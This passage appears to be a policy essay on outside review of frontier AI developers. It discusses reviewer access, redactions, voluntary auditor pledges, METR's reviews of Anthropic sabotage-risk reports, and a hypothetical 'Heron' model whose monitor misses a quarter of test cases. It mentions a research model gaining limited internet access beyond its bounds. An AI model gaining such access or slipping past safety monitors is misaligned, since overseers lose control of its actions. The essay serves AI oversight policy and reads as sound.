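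A review at these points is useful to the extent that the reviewer can reach someone who is able to say no. Suppose an outside reviewer tells Heron's provider, a week before release, that its monitor misses a quarter of test cases. The report goes to the head of safety, who can advise but not delay. The release board then sees the monitor described on a slide as "generally effective". This is an opaque handoff within one company, and the reviewer's excellent access has made no difference to the decision. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, which shows that it can stop work when it chooses to. Getting a delay is harder when an outsider wants one and the company does not.

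The US government has so far relied on promises. In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

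The order of those dates is awkward because the companies will choose auditors before they know the standards their controls have to meet. Hiring an auditor also doesn't determine what the auditor may read. One company could give its auditor office space and access to internal systems while another provided only public documents, and both would have an auditor by December 31. The Accord is voluntary, so an auditor who objects to a release will probably depend on the company's own rules to delay it.

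A law could give someone outside the company the power to delay or block a model, but how often they could use it would depend on the law's wording. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress set an enormously high bar for the government to block a company's AI systems. He also reports that Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. If officials must prove that catastrophe is likely before they can delay a model, a finding like METR's, that the evidence falls far short of ruling out misalignment, may not be enough.

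### Stating the access, checking the redactions, answering the findings

The easiest improvement is for reviewers to publish a statement of what access they had, as METR already does. METR's readers could see that the misalignment review rested on a single document, and that the later assessment rested on interviews and internal data. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes such a statement for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where it notes otherwise, no company redacted further information important to METR's conclusions. The statement would be more useful if it also listed the requests that a company refused, since readers can learn more from a refusal than from a long list of documents supplied. But it shows readers only how much the reviewer saw, and they still cannot judge the evidence themselves.

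An outside check on redactions would partly solve that problem. METR has done something similar for Anthropic's own reports. It read both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR (2026) later saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report. But when Anthropic redacts METR's own work, METR can tell readers where a redaction matters but has no neutral body to appeal to. A second reader with no stake in either organisation could compare each missing passage with Anthropic's reason for removing it and consider whether a summary would do instead. Special advocates in British courts do much the same with secret evidence.

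The second reader should also ask whether the public version leaves the right overall impression, because checking passages one at a time would not catch the distortion in the Heron monitor example, where every omission was justified. One way to test this is to give the public version to one group of experts and the private version to another, and ask both the same questions. If the first group thinks the monitor catches about 94% of bad behaviour and the second thinks 75%, the company can publish the overall rate without describing any of the misses. This test would require more experts whom the company trusts with its secrets, and small groups may differ by chance, so it makes sense only for the few claims on which a release depends.

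Neither remedy makes anyone respond to what the reviewer found. METR criticised the February report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so it published two reviews, one of the original and one anticipating the changes. It recommended that readers use the first. That was sensible, because if a company quietly corrects its report, the criticism can look mistaken. A duty to answer would keep both the criticism and the correction on record. The person who approves the release would have to reply in writing to each serious finding and either fix the problem, explain why the reviewer is wrong, or accept the risk under their own name.

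Such a duty would not give the reviewer a veto, so a mistaken reviewer could not block a release, but a reckless company could still go ahead with one. A company could also answer every finding politely and change nothing. If the company could not release the model until it had finished its answers, and the reviewer had a fixed number of days to raise objections, neither side could gain much by stalling. Confidential findings could go to a government body with the same deadline, while the public learned how many there were and how many the company had rejected.
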